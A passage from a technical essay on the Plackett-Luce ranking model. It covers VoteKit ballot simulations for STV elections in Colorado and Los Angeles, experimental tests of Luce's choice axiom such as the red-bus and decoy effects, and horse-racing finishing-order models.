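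VoteKit has two versions of the Plackett-Luce model. The name version multiplies each interval by its cohesion parameter and combines the results into one urn. X1 has a share of 0.6, X2 and X3 have 0.075 each, and each Y candidate has 0.083. The voter draws names from this urn without replacement, as in the basic model.

The slate version first assigns a slate to each place. Each place goes to X with probability 0.75 and to Y with probability 0.25, until one slate runs out of candidates. VoteKit then fills in the names by drawing without replacement from each slate's interval.

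Both versions put an X candidate first on 75% of ballots, but they differ after that. If X1 comes first in the name version, the remaining X candidates have a combined strength of 0.15 and the Y candidates 0.25, so an X candidate takes second place only 37.5% of the time, compared with 75% in the slate version. Over all ballots, X candidates fill the top two places 33% of the time in the name version and 56% in the slate version. If the three X candidates were equally strong, the name version's figure would rise to 50% and the slate version's would stay the same. In the name version, a dominant candidate therefore makes a bloc's voters less likely to fill their lower places from their own slate.

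The slate version breaks Luce's axiom because the odds of X2 over Y1 are 0.9 to 1 for first place, but 4.5 to 1 for second place once X1 has taken first. Only the order within each slate follows the Plackett-Luce model.

### The Bradley-Terry and Cambridge samplers

VoteKit's Bradley-Terry generators assign probabilities to whole ballots instead of filling one place at a time. The name version gives each ranking a probability proportional to the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities for all its pairs, which is the 1957 model of Mallows described earlier. The slate version does the same with slates, using a factor equal to the cohesion parameter for each pair that ranks a candidate from the voter's own slate above a rival, and one minus that parameter for each pair in the opposite order. The table compares the two slate versions for a voter in bloc X, with two candidates on each slate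 and a cohesion parameter of 0.9.

| Order of slates | Plackett-Luce | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| X X Y Y | 81% | 87.9% |
| X Y X Y | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| Y X X Y | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| X Y Y X | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Y X Y X | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Y Y X X | 1.0% | 0.01% |

A rival comes first on 10% of the Plackett-Luce ballots and 1.2% of the Bradley-Terry ballots, so the same cohesion parameter represents different degrees of loyalty in the two generators. VoteKit Lite, the web version, labels the slate Plackett-Luce model the "impulsive voter" and the slate Bradley-Terry model the "deliberative voter". The Bradley-Terry model takes more computing. According to VoteKit's *Real and Simulated Profiles*, exact sampling becomes too cumbersome above 12 candidates, and users must switch to an approximate method.

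The Cambridge sampler takes the order of slates from real ballots cast in the 2009 to 2017 city council elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the lab and local organisers classified each candidate as white or a person of colour. According to VoteKit's *More Ballot Generators*, the cohesion parameter decides which slate comes first on a simulated ballot. The sampler then picks a historical ballot that began with the same kind of candidate and copies its pattern, including its length. It uses the Plackett-Luce model only to fill in the names. The Cambridge sampler can therefore produce short ballots, while both Plackett-Luce versions rank every candidate.

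VoteKit's documentation makes "no claims that these models accurately predict real voting behavior". A simulation can show how a voting rule handles a given kind of ballot, but not whether voters would cast such ballots.

### Which settings give a dominant candidate

Users can enter the shares in each interval themselves or let VoteKit draw them from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter a (alpha in the software). Two papers describe this parameter's effect in opposite ways. *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (Laird, Malmskog and colleagues, 2026) says that a larger value makes a preferred candidate more likely, while *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) says that it makes candidates more equal.

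As with the gamma strengths discussed earlier, a smaller value of a gives a few dominant candidates. The density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power a − 1. If a is above 1, a share near zero brings the product near zero, so very unequal shares are rare. If a is below 1, the product grows without limit as a share approaches zero, so tiny shares are common. Sana and colleagues have the direction right, but Laird and colleagues print the correct density and describe its effect backwards.

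VoteKit's own examples agree. With three candidates, a = 0.1 produced shares of 0.9997, 0.0003 and 0, and a = 10 produced 0.30, 0.39 and 0.30. In VoteKit's *Ballot Generators from Parameters*, two candidates drawn with a = 1,000 have shares of 0.49 and 0.51. For five candidates, the density gives these figures:

| a | Chance that one candidate has more than half the strength | Average share of the candidate in first place |
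|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 72% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 58% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |

### The Colorado House

Laird and colleagues estimated how many seats each party would win in Colorado's 65-member House under the single transferable vote. Under this system, a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and all of that candidate's votes pass on. They merged the existing districts into 13 five-seat districts in 10,000 different ways. With five seats, the quota is one sixth of the votes.

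The researchers took the number of voters for each party from the 2022 race for attorney general and gave each district nine candidates. They used exit polls to set the cohesion parameter at 0.93 for Democrats and 0.88 for Republicans. They chose the slate Plackett-Luce model because they thought real voters put party before candidate, and they set every concentration parameter to 1. They then shortened the ballots to lengths adapted from the 2019 council election in Cambridge, so that 10% of ballots named one candidate, 24% named five and 11% named all nine.

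In the simulated elections, Democrats won 38.2 seats on average, 2.5 more than the 35.7 they would have won if each district's results had been proportional. In the actual 2022 election, held in single-member districts, they won 46. Laird and colleagues attribute the small advantage over proportionality to Republicans' lower cohesion. A measure that counts voters who support the other party's slate gives an expected 37.3 Democratic seats, so cohesion would explain about 1.6 of the 2.5 extra seats.

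It is less clear how much of the drop from 46 seats comes from the voting rule. In an earlier study that drew single-member districts at random and kept plurality voting, Democrats won 38.4 seats on average, with the same range of 35 to 42. Laird and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the match because the two studies used different election data. But it raises the possibility that much of the drop comes from replacing the actual map with an average over many maps.

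Simulations run before these parameters were chosen varied the candidates' strengths while keeping the parties fully cohesive, and the seats stayed proportional. The paper describes the runs with a = 2 as having a strong candidate in each party and those with a = 1/2 as having none, which is the wrong way round. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the candidates' strengths can't change how many seats a fully cohesive party wins. If every Democrat ranks all the Democratic candidates first, no vote leaves the party while one of its candidates is still in the race. A party with 55% of the votes has 3.3 quotas and wins three seats, and the other party has 2.7 quotas and wins two. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the rule handles a dominant candidate.

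The mistake matters more where they varied strength and cohesion together. They report that a party can lose seats by having a strong candidate if the other party's support is evenly divided. In one extreme case, Republicans won a narrow majority when Democrats had low cohesion and a strong candidate, while Republicans had high cohesion and evenly matched candidates. If these runs used the same labels, the Democrats were actually the party with evenly matched candidates. Their low cohesion may explain the loss by itself, since a difference in cohesion alone also had a large effect. The main results all use a = 1, so the mistake does not affect them.

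### Los Angeles

Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, simulated ranked ballots for the Los Angeles City Council. Council candidates differ by district, so the simulation used six candidates from the 2022 mayoral primary as stand-ins in every district. Karen Bass, Mike Feuer and Gina Viola formed a progressive slate, and Rick Caruso, Kevin de León and Andrew Kim a moderate one. Cannon and Rosenman generated ballots for each of more than 900 precincts with the Cambridge sampler and a cohesion parameter of 0.75. They based the sizes of the blocs on the votes for Bass and Caruso in the general election.

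They then drew 300,000 maps for each council size from 15 to 33 single-member districts and counted the ballots by instant-runoff voting. Only Bass and Caruso ever won a district. They also tested five districts with three seats each under the single transferable vote, where the quota is a quarter of the votes. Bass and Caruso each won a seat in every district. The third seat typically went to Viola in three or four districts and to de León in one or two.

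The paper describes the candidates' strengths in two ways. In the main text, they match each precinct's primary votes, but the supplement gives a concentration parameter of 0.9, which would mean they were drawn at random. VoteKit accepts either fixed shares or random draws. Random draws in hundreds of precincts would have left the three candidates on each slate about equally strong across a district. Bass and Caruso won everywhere, which suggests that the strengths came from the primary votes.

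Those two candidates together received nearly 80% of the primary vote, and no one else received more than 8%, so their success in the simulation follows almost directly from the inputs. The third seat depends much more on lower preferences. The order of slates on the ballots comes from white candidates and candidates of colour in Cambridge, and the simulation applies it to progressives and moderates in Los Angeles. The simulation also uses the same ballots for every map, so the spread in the results shows the effect of district boundaries but not of chance in the ballots.

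### Scoring rules against Arrow's axioms

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet three conditions at once: it must rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does, its order of two candidates must not depend on how voters rank the others, and it must not simply copy one voter's ranking. Sana and colleagues replaced the first two pass-or-fail conditions with scores from 0 to 1. For the majority score, they find the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the outcome. If 30% agree, the score is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If at least half agree on every pair, the score is 1. For the stability score, they remove each candidate in turn, run the rule again and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. If none do, the score is 1.

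The simulations consisted of 100 elections of 1,000 ballots for each setting, with concentration parameters of 2 and 3 for candidates of similar strength and 1/2 and 1/3 for a dominant candidate. The voting rules compared were Borda, plurality, the single transferable vote, and two rules that give a point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. Borda consistently did best on both scores, as it did in 1,070 real Scottish local elections.

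The generator was a Bradley-Terry type, so the result applies to the Plackett-Luce model only by analogy. In a large electorate that shares one Plackett-Luce urn, Borda and plurality both rank the candidates by strength, so both would score 1. With 1,000 voters, chance affects the weakest candidates most. Among five candidates drawn with a = 1/3, each has an 11% chance of a share below one in a thousand. Plurality must rank such a candidate by a few votes or a tie-break, while Borda uses the whole ballot.

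### The map of elections

Specialists in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting, seldom use the Plackett-Luce model in their experiments. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) surveys 163 papers from three conference series and does not include Plackett-Luce among the popular models it describes. Of the 130 papers that used ranked ballots, 54.6% used equal strengths, and 28.5% used the one-parameter Mallows model, in which each departure from a central order makes a ballot less likely by a fixed factor. In 20%, voters ranked candidates by distance in a space, and 15.3% used an urn of complete rankings in which every ranking drawn becomes more likely to appear again. These shares overlap because some papers used several models.

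Terzopoulou's *Voting with Limited Energy* used the Plackett-Luce model to simulate 3,000 elections with five candidates and between 10 and 1,000 voters, according to the survey's online database, the Guide to Experiments in COMSOC. The researchers who wrote the survey also provide software for drawing ballots from the model, with instructions in prefsampling's *Plackett-Luce Models*.

In *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues developed a way to compare simulated elections with real ones. They describe each election by a table of how often each candidate takes each place, like the earlier table for candidates A to E. To compare two elections, they first match the candidates so that the two tables are as similar as possible. The distance between the elections is then the amount of probability that must move between places to turn one table into the other, multiplied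 by the number of places it moves. An algorithm uses these distances to place the elections on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

Four extreme elections mark the directions on this map. In the identity election, all voters cast the same ballot. In the uniformity election, every ranking is equally common. In the stratification election, voters agree on which half of the candidates is better and on nothing else. In the antagonism election, half the voters rank the candidates in one order and the other half rank them in the reverse order.

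None of the 480 synthetic elections on the map comes from the Plackett-Luce model, but we can work out where its elections would lie. Equal strengths give uniformity, and strengths that fall very steeply give elections close to identity. If half the candidates share one strength and the other half share a far lower one, the election is close to stratification. Uniformity and identity are 8 units apart, and the five-candidate example is 3.8 from uniformity and 4.7 from identity, so it lies near the line between them. A single urn cannot produce an election close to antagonism, but two opposed blocs with little noise can.

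Szufa and colleagues found that real elections rarely fall near antagonism on the map. For realistic data, Boehmer and colleagues recommend models that land in the triangle between identity, uniformity and elections in which voters and candidates are points in a space of two or more dimensions. Mallows elections lie along the side of this triangle between identity and uniformity. In *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021) found that a variant of the Mallows model matches real elections particularly well. An electorate with one Plackett-Luce urn can lie in much the same part of the map as Mallows elections.

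That is weak evidence that voters rank as the model assumes, because the map uses only how often each candidate takes each place. In Sauermann's electorate of random rotations, every candidate takes every place equally often, so it lies at the same point on the map as an electorate whose candidates have equal strengths. But with five candidates, the rotations include only five of the 120 possible rankings.

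## Choice experiments that test Luce's axiom

Choice experiments can test the model's assumption about choice more directly than the map of elections can. Experimenters change the menu, the set of alternatives on offer, and check whether the odds between the remaining alternatives stay the same.

### What happens when the menu changes

Suppose people choose between A and B, whose strengths are 8 and 4. Under Luce's axiom, 67% choose A and 33% choose B. Adding C, with strength 2, changes the shares to 57%, 29% and 14%. A and B each lose one seventh of their previous share, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1.

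An experimenter can offer both menus to the same people at different times, or assign each person to one menu at random. Either way, the test compares A's share of the choices that went to A or B between the two menus. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in this share from 67% to 62%, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 1,400 people per menu who choose A or B. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) report in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that Luce made a similar calculation in 1959 and also arrived at thousands of observations.

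Some sets of menus cannot test the axiom. If an experiment offers only {A, B} and {B, C}, every possible result fits some set of strengths exactly. Seshadri and Ugander link each alternative to every menu that contains it, and the axiom restricts the results only if these links form a loop. Adding {A, C} or {A, B, C} creates a loop. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out what the axiom implies for any collection of menus, including cases where nobody chooses some of the alternatives.

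Experiments can also test weaker consequences of the axiom. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that it implies weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles. Finding no cycle is weak support for the axiom, because many other models rule out cycles too.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He considered a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. The example is now usually told with buses instead of recordings.

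Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal strengths. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The two buses must have equal strengths, so the axiom implies that the car and each bus get a third of the commuters. But nobody who preferred driving has a reason to stop. We would expect the car to keep 50% and each bus to get 25%, which changes the odds of car over red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

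The duplicate bus also distorts the rest of the ranking. Suppose the drivers rank the car first and the two buses in random order, while the others rank both buses above the car. The table compares the car's place in these rankings with its place under three versions of the Plackett-Luce model. The first version takes its strengths from the pairwise results, which are all even. The second takes them from the first places, which give the car twice the strength of each bus. The third uses the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable.

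| Car's place | Commuters | Strengths from pairs | Strengths from first places | Best-fitting strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 33% | 50% | 28% |
| Second | 0% | 33% | 33% | 32% |
| Third | 50% | 33% | 17% | 40% |

The best-fitting strength of the car is only 0.78 times that of a bus, although the car gets twice as many first places as either bus. Every commuter who puts one bus first then chooses the other bus over the car, which lowers the car's fitted strength. The drivers' second choices are between the two buses, so they do not offset this.

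A near-duplicate has the same effect on an election. Suppose a second candidate just like A, with strength 8, joins the five-candidate example. In the model, one of the two comes first on 67% of ballots, up from 50% for A alone, and B drops from 25% to 17%. If voters see the two as interchangeable, the pair still gets only 50% of first places, split equally, and B keeps its 25%. The pair would also fill the top two places on about half the ballots, compared with 33% in the model. The model therefore overstates how often one of the pair comes first and understates how often they take both top places.

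### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory that can handle the bus example. It treats each alternative as a collection of features, or aspects, each with a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, rejects every alternative that lacks it, and repeats this until one alternative is left. Aspects that all the alternatives share do not affect the choice. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe a version for two alternatives that Frank Restle had suggested in the early 1960s.

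Suppose the car has one aspect of weight 10. The two buses share an aspect of weight 9, such as not having to park, and each has a colour of weight 1. When commuters choose between the car and the red bus, each option has a total weight of 10, so half take the bus. When both buses are available, the total weight is 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21. A commuter then chooses the car with probability 10/21, or 48%. A commuter chooses the red bus by picking its colour, or by picking the shared aspect and then choosing the red bus from the two buses. The probability of this is 1/21 + 9/21 × 1/2, or 26%.

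If no two alternatives share an aspect, the first aspect selected settles the choice, and each alternative wins in proportion to its total weight. This is Luce's rule, so the axiom should be close to correct when the alternatives are about equally dissimilar. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived elimination by aspects from random utilities and found that both Luce's rule and the Plackett-Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit, are special cases of it. Chatterjee and colleagues mention widespread dissatisfaction with Luce's axiom and call Tversky's theory a popular alternative.

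Economists often use a simpler remedy, the nested logit model, which sorts the alternatives into groups called nests. The axiom holds within each nest but not necessarily between nests. The two buses would go into one nest. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, show that nested logit is equivalent to elimination by aspects when the aspects form a tree. VoteKit's slate model uses a similar idea.

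### Two groups who each obey the axiom

A mixed population can violate the axiom even when every member obeys it, as with the two opposed blocs earlier, so the bus example does not prove that any individual violates it. Suppose everyone follows Luce's rule exactly, but half the commuters give the car a strength of 4 and each bus a strength of 1, and the other half give the car 1 and each bus 4. Their combined choices would still violate the axiom.

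| Menu | Choice | Car fans | Bus fans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, red bus | Car | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| | Red bus | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Car, red bus, blue bus | Car | 67% | 11% | 39% |
| | Red bus | 17% | 44% | 31% |
| | Blue bus | 17% | 44% | 31% |

Within each group, adding the blue bus doesn't change the odds of choosing the car over the red bus. Across all commuters, those odds rise from 1:1 to 1.27:1, because the blue bus is chosen mostly by people who already preferred the red one. If each group's preference were 100 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the car would keep 49% of commuters, close to the 50% expected in Debreu's objection.

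The course notes *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* illustrate the difference between a person and a population with a joke about Groucho Marx, who changes his order to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also has fish. His preference between two dishes depends on a third, which is irrational. In a population, adding a third option can shift the odds between two others even if no individual is irrational in this way.

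Mixing groups cannot explain every violation, however. Adding an alternative lowers the share of every existing one within each group, so it also lowers their average shares over the groups. Mixtures therefore satisfy regularity, which means that adding an alternative never raises the chance of choosing an existing one. Elimination by aspects also satisfies it. When Luce reviewed the evidence in *The choice axiom after twenty years* in 1977, he considered regularity the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted.

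### Decoys

Five years later, *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) also contradicted regularity. The researchers asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two attributes. In each category, a target and a competitor each had one advantage. For example, one beer was 80 cents cheaper and the other scored 20 points higher on quality. The decoy was worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. If the cheaper beer was the target, the decoy could be a beer at the same price with a lower quality score.

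As expected, only about 2% chose the decoy, but its presence drew people to the target, which is known as the attraction effect. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Among the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% favoured the target when the decoy was present. The difference was statistically significant, but only marginally so if switches to the decoy counted against the target. Huber and colleagues suspected that students repeated their earlier answers, and comparisons between different groups of students gave larger effects. In one, 44% chose a particular car from a pair and 66% chose it when a decoy was present.

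No set of strengths can describe these choices. Since nobody prefers the decoy to the target, the decoy's strength must be negligible compared with the target's. The target and competitor are about equally strong, so people would also have to choose the competitor over the decoy almost every time. But the decoy is better than the competitor in one respect, so some people would choose it from that pair. Luce avoided the problem by restricting the theory to menus without dominated alternatives.

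In the attraction effect, adding a decoy increases choices of the similar alternative that dominates it, whereas the blue bus in the similarity objection takes choices from the similar red bus. A new alternative's resemblance to an old one is therefore not enough to predict which way the odds will move.

The attraction effect has several possible explanations. A low-quality decoy stretches the range of quality scores, which may make the competitor's advantage look smaller. People may assume that every product on offer is popular. Or they may prefer an easy comparison, and the easiest is between the target and the decoy, which is clearly worse. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for the popularity explanation with beer, cars and television sets. They attributed much of the effect's size to seven variables, including how well people knew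 the product, how involved they were in the task and how similar the decoy seemed to the target.

In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013) found context effects in simple perceptual decisions as well. To test for the attraction effect, they compared two menus: X and Y with a decoy near X, and X and Y with a decoy near Y. If X does better against Y in the first menu than in the second, the odds between them have changed and the axiom fails. If nobody picks either decoy, regularity fails too. X's share in the first menu and Y's share in the second then add up to more than 100%, so at least one must exceed its share when only X and Y are offered.

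In later marketing experiments, other researchers found no sign of the effect when people tasted drinks, chose popcorn by brand and flavour, or judged apartment views from photographs. They suspect that the effect depends on how an experiment presents the attributes, since dozens of studies that found it had used highly stylised descriptions. Numerical descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in perceptual experiments. But voters seldom compare candidates on two numerical scales, so we can't tell much from these experiments about how often a weak candidate helps a similar, stronger one on real ballots.

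### Testing the axiom on large sets of choices

The classic experiments used menus of two or three alternatives. For larger problems, economists developed general statistical tests from 1977 onwards. Most estimate the strengths twice, with and without some alternatives, and reject the axiom if the estimates differ too much. The researcher must decide which alternatives to leave out. A worse problem is that in simulations by Cheng and Long, which Seshadri and Ugander recount, the tests often rejected the axiom for data generated from Luce's rule, even in very large samples, and often accepted it for data from other models. A pass or fail on such a test in an older study is therefore weak evidence for or against the axiom.

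Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, tested how often the axiom fails on several datasets. They compared how often people chose i over j with and without a third alternative k on the menu. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) describes how their algorithm uses the results to build the nests. If k changes the odds between i and j, the three cannot all be equally unrelated, and the pattern of changes indicates which ones belong in the same nest. The analyst therefore does not have to guess the nests.

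No method can test the axiom in full generality with a modest amount of data. Ten alternatives give 1,013 menus of two or more, and twenty give more than a million. People could follow Luce's rule on nearly all of them and depart from it on the rest in countless different ways. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, the number of observations needed to detect departures of total size δ across all menus grows at least as fast as

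√n × 2^(n/2) / ((log n)^(5/2) × δ²).

Ignoring the slowly changing factors, adding two alternatives doubles the required sample size. Restricting the test to pairs greatly reduces the lower bound, to n/δ². No test can need less data than this in the worst case, but a test that matches the bound may not exist. A researcher who expects a particular violation, such as a decoy effect, can look for it with far less data.

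### How large the violations are

Large violations of Luce's axiom in menus that researchers designed to produce them are weak evidence about ordinary menus. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, compared designed menus with random ones. Participants saw a picture of a target food and chose the most similar item from three or four others. The axiom applies to these similarity judgments as it does to preferences, as long as the target stays the same.

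In the designed part, 207 people each answered one of two versions of every question, and the versions differed in a single item. In one question with a kiwi and a raspberry, adding a strawberry led more people to choose the kiwi, and adding a pear instead led more to choose the raspberry. The new fruit seems to have drawn attention to colour and made the odd one out more appealing. In the random part, the researchers drew four options for each of 100 targets and then removed one option at a time, which gave five menus per target with about 30 answers each.

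Tests on both datasets rejected the axiom. A classical test gave p-values of 0.000015 for the designed menus and 0.00002 for the random ones, and a more cautious Bayesian test gave 0.041 and 0.0056. A further model measured the size of the violations by letting each item's log strength shift randomly from menu to menu. The standard deviation of these shifts was 0.29 for the designed menus, compared with 2.1 for the log strengths themselves. For the random menus it was 0.21, compared with 1.6. In data simulated from Luce's rule, the standard deviation of the shifts was only 0.05.

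The relative size was roughly one seventh in both cases. For the random menus, a typical shift would turn even odds between two items into about 57 to 43. Luce's rule therefore gets most of the differences between items right, but an error of that size could reverse a close contest.

Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether a mixture of people with different preferences could explain the violations. They calculated how surprising each participant's answers were, given everyone's answers, and compared the most and least surprising participants. The gap was larger than expected (p = 0.03), but it was no longer significant when they removed one outlier (p = 0.27). They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous. The test doesn't establish this, because it can find unusual individuals but can miss two groups of equal size. If half the participants always chose one of two items and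 the other half always chose the other, every answer would be equally surprising and the gap would be zero. Mixing therefore remains a possible explanation for some of the violations.

### Rankings that depend on what is left

A ranking contains a sequence of choices from shrinking menus, so models of context can replace Luce's rule at each step. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, developed a suitable choice model, and Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) turned it into a ranking model in *Learning Rich Rankings*. The chance of choosing x from a menu S is proportional to

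exp(sum of u(x, z) over all other alternatives z in S),

where u(x, z) is the effect on x of having z on the menu. If z has the same effect on every rival, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. Otherwise a blue bus can hurt the red bus more than it hurts the car. For ten alternatives there are 90 such effects, compared with nine free strengths. To save data, the researchers usually describe each alternative by two short lists of numbers and calculate the effects from those.

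They fitted both models to part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per ranking (lower is better). The contextual model here uses lists of eight numbers.

| Data | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 |
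| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
| Search engine results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Collection of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 |

The sushi figures are easiest to interpret, because each person ranked all ten items. If every order were equally likely, the figure would be 15.10. Plackett-Luce lowers it by 0.86 and the contextual model by 1.63, so a single set of strengths gives only about half of the contextual model's improvement. The contextual model gives a typical sushi ranking about twice the probability that Plackett-Luce does. On the collection of complete rankings, however, the contextual model shows no gain over Plackett-Luce.

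In the three Irish elections, the two models predicted the first choice about equally well, and the improvement came in the next few places. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters list the candidates of one party and then stop, so once a voter has chosen one member of a party, the others become more likely.

This could be an effect of the menu, but a mixture of party supporters would produce the same pattern. In the commuter example, the contextual model can reproduce the rankings as closely as we like, but only by making a bus almost certain to beat the car whenever the car and one bus remain. It would then predict that nearly everyone making a fresh choice between the car and one bus takes the bus, when half of them drive. The prediction is wrong because the people who face that menu partway through a ranking have already put a bus first, so they are not a random sample of commuters.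 To separate context from differences between people, an experimenter has to vary the menu offered to comparable groups, or have the same people choose from several menus.

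## Whether one set of strengths governs every position

In the Plackett-Luce model, an alternative has the same strength whether a voter is filling first place or fourth. Fitting the model to whole rankings tests this only indirectly, because the strengths are estimated from every place at once. A better test uses first-place chances from a separate source, such as betting odds at racetracks or chip counts at poker tables. In surveys, analysts can estimate strengths from first choices alone and check whether they also fit the lower ranks.

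### Win odds and the lower places

*Order statistics of horse racing and the randomly broken stick* (2016) compares the winning chances implied by betting odds with actual winning frequencies in races with at least five runners. The favourite has an implied chance of 32% and wins 34% of the time, and for the second favourite both figures are 20%. The chances are also distributed much like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points, which is the gamma model with a = 1.

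Harville (1973) showed in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions* how to calculate the probability of any order of finish from the win chances alone. Harville's formula is the Plackett-Luce model with win chances as strengths, so if horse i wins, horse j comes second with probability pⱼ/(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are their chances of winning. Chatterjee and colleagues mention a successful group of bettors who use the formula to judge the lower places, where the betting public is less accurate. They estimate that perhaps one race in four offers an opportunity for profit, although the track keeps 17% of the stakes.

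The professional gambler Bill Benter judged the formula more harshly in 1994. According to the blogger cyda's 2020 summary, *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, Benter found the formula significantly biased and warned that betting on it leads to serious errors. The formula overrates favourites in the lower places: a favourite that fails to win comes second less often than predicted, and outsiders come second more often.

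Benter's remedy was to raise the shares to a power that depends on the place. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A Mixture of Experts Model for Rank Data*, who later applied the remedy to Irish voters, write the probability of a ranking as a product with one factor for each place t:

p(aₜ)^αₜ / [p(aₜ)^αₜ + p(aₜ₊₁)^αₜ + … + p(aₙ)^αₜ].

The dampening exponent αₜ for place t is 1 for first place and usually lower for later places. If every αₜ is 1, the model is Plackett-Luce. If αₜ is 0, all the remaining alternatives are equally likely to take place t. The odds of a over b at place t are (pₐ/p_b)^αₜ, so an exponent of 0.76 has the same effect as multiplying the noise parameter β by 0.76 for that place.

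In the five-candidate example, A's odds against B are 2 to 1 at every place in the Plackett-Luce model. With an exponent of 0.76 for second place, they fall to 2^0.76, or 1.69 to 1. Suppose C comes first. A then takes second place with probability 8/14, or 57%, in the original model. With the exponent, the strengths 8, 4, 1 and 1 become 4.86, 2.87, 1 and 1, and A's chance is 50%. Averaging over all possible winners gives these chances of second place:

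| Candidate | Plackett-Luce | Exponent 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| B | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| C | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| D | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| E | 9.6% | 12.4% |

The chance that A and B finish first and second in that order drops from 25% to 21.9%. A bettor who relied on Harville's formula would overvalue a bet on that result by 14%, nearly as much as the track's cut.

### Running times

Dampening exponents describe the bias but don't explain it. A possible cause is that Harville's formula treats running times as exponential, and therefore memoryless, so a favourite that has not yet finished is as likely as ever to finish next. Real running times cluster around a typical value, so a favourite that has already lost is probably running slower than usual.

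Henery proposed normal running times in 1981, and Stern proposed gamma running times in 1990. In Stern's model, each competitor collects points at random moments, at its own rate, and finishes on reaching r points. With r = 1 this is the exponential clock, and as r grows it approaches Henery's model. A competitor that finishes very early must have collected all r points unusually fast, so early in the race the odds that i finishes next rather than j are close to (θᵢ/θⱼ)^r. These odds move towards θᵢ/θⱼ as the race goes on. The contest for the lower places is therefore more even, although no competitor's rate changes.

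Both models take a lot of computing because the running times must first be matched to the win odds. To find a shortcut, Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992), in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, calculated second-place chances from Henery's model and worked out which exponent would reproduce the odds between each pair of beaten horses. The exponent hardly varied, averaging 0.77 in Hong Kong, 0.76 at the Meadowlands in the United States and 0.78 in Japan, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03. For third place the averages were 0.65, 0.64 and 0.66. Estimates that used the finishing results gave about 0.76 for second place and 0.62 for third, and Lo and Bacon-Shone adopted these values.

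They then compared how well the models predicted the top finishers. The table gives each model's log-likelihood, which is the sum over races of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. Values closer to zero are better.

| Result predicted | Races | Harville | Henery | Exponents 0.76 and 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two in order, Meadowlands | 510 | −1,875.8 | −1,859.6 | −1,859.3 |
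| First two in either order, Hong Kong | 4,153 | −13,619.3 | −13,589.6 | −13,587.0 |
| First three in order, Meadowlands | 120 | −711.5 | −699.8 | −699.7 |
| First three in order, Hong Kong | 1,809 | −10,748.0 | −10,667.3 | −10,667.8 |

Harville's formula does worst in every row, and the exponents do as well as the model they approximate. The difference per race is modest. In a typical Hong Kong race, Henery's model gave the actual first three about 5% more probability than Harville's formula did. At the Meadowlands, it gave them about 10% more.

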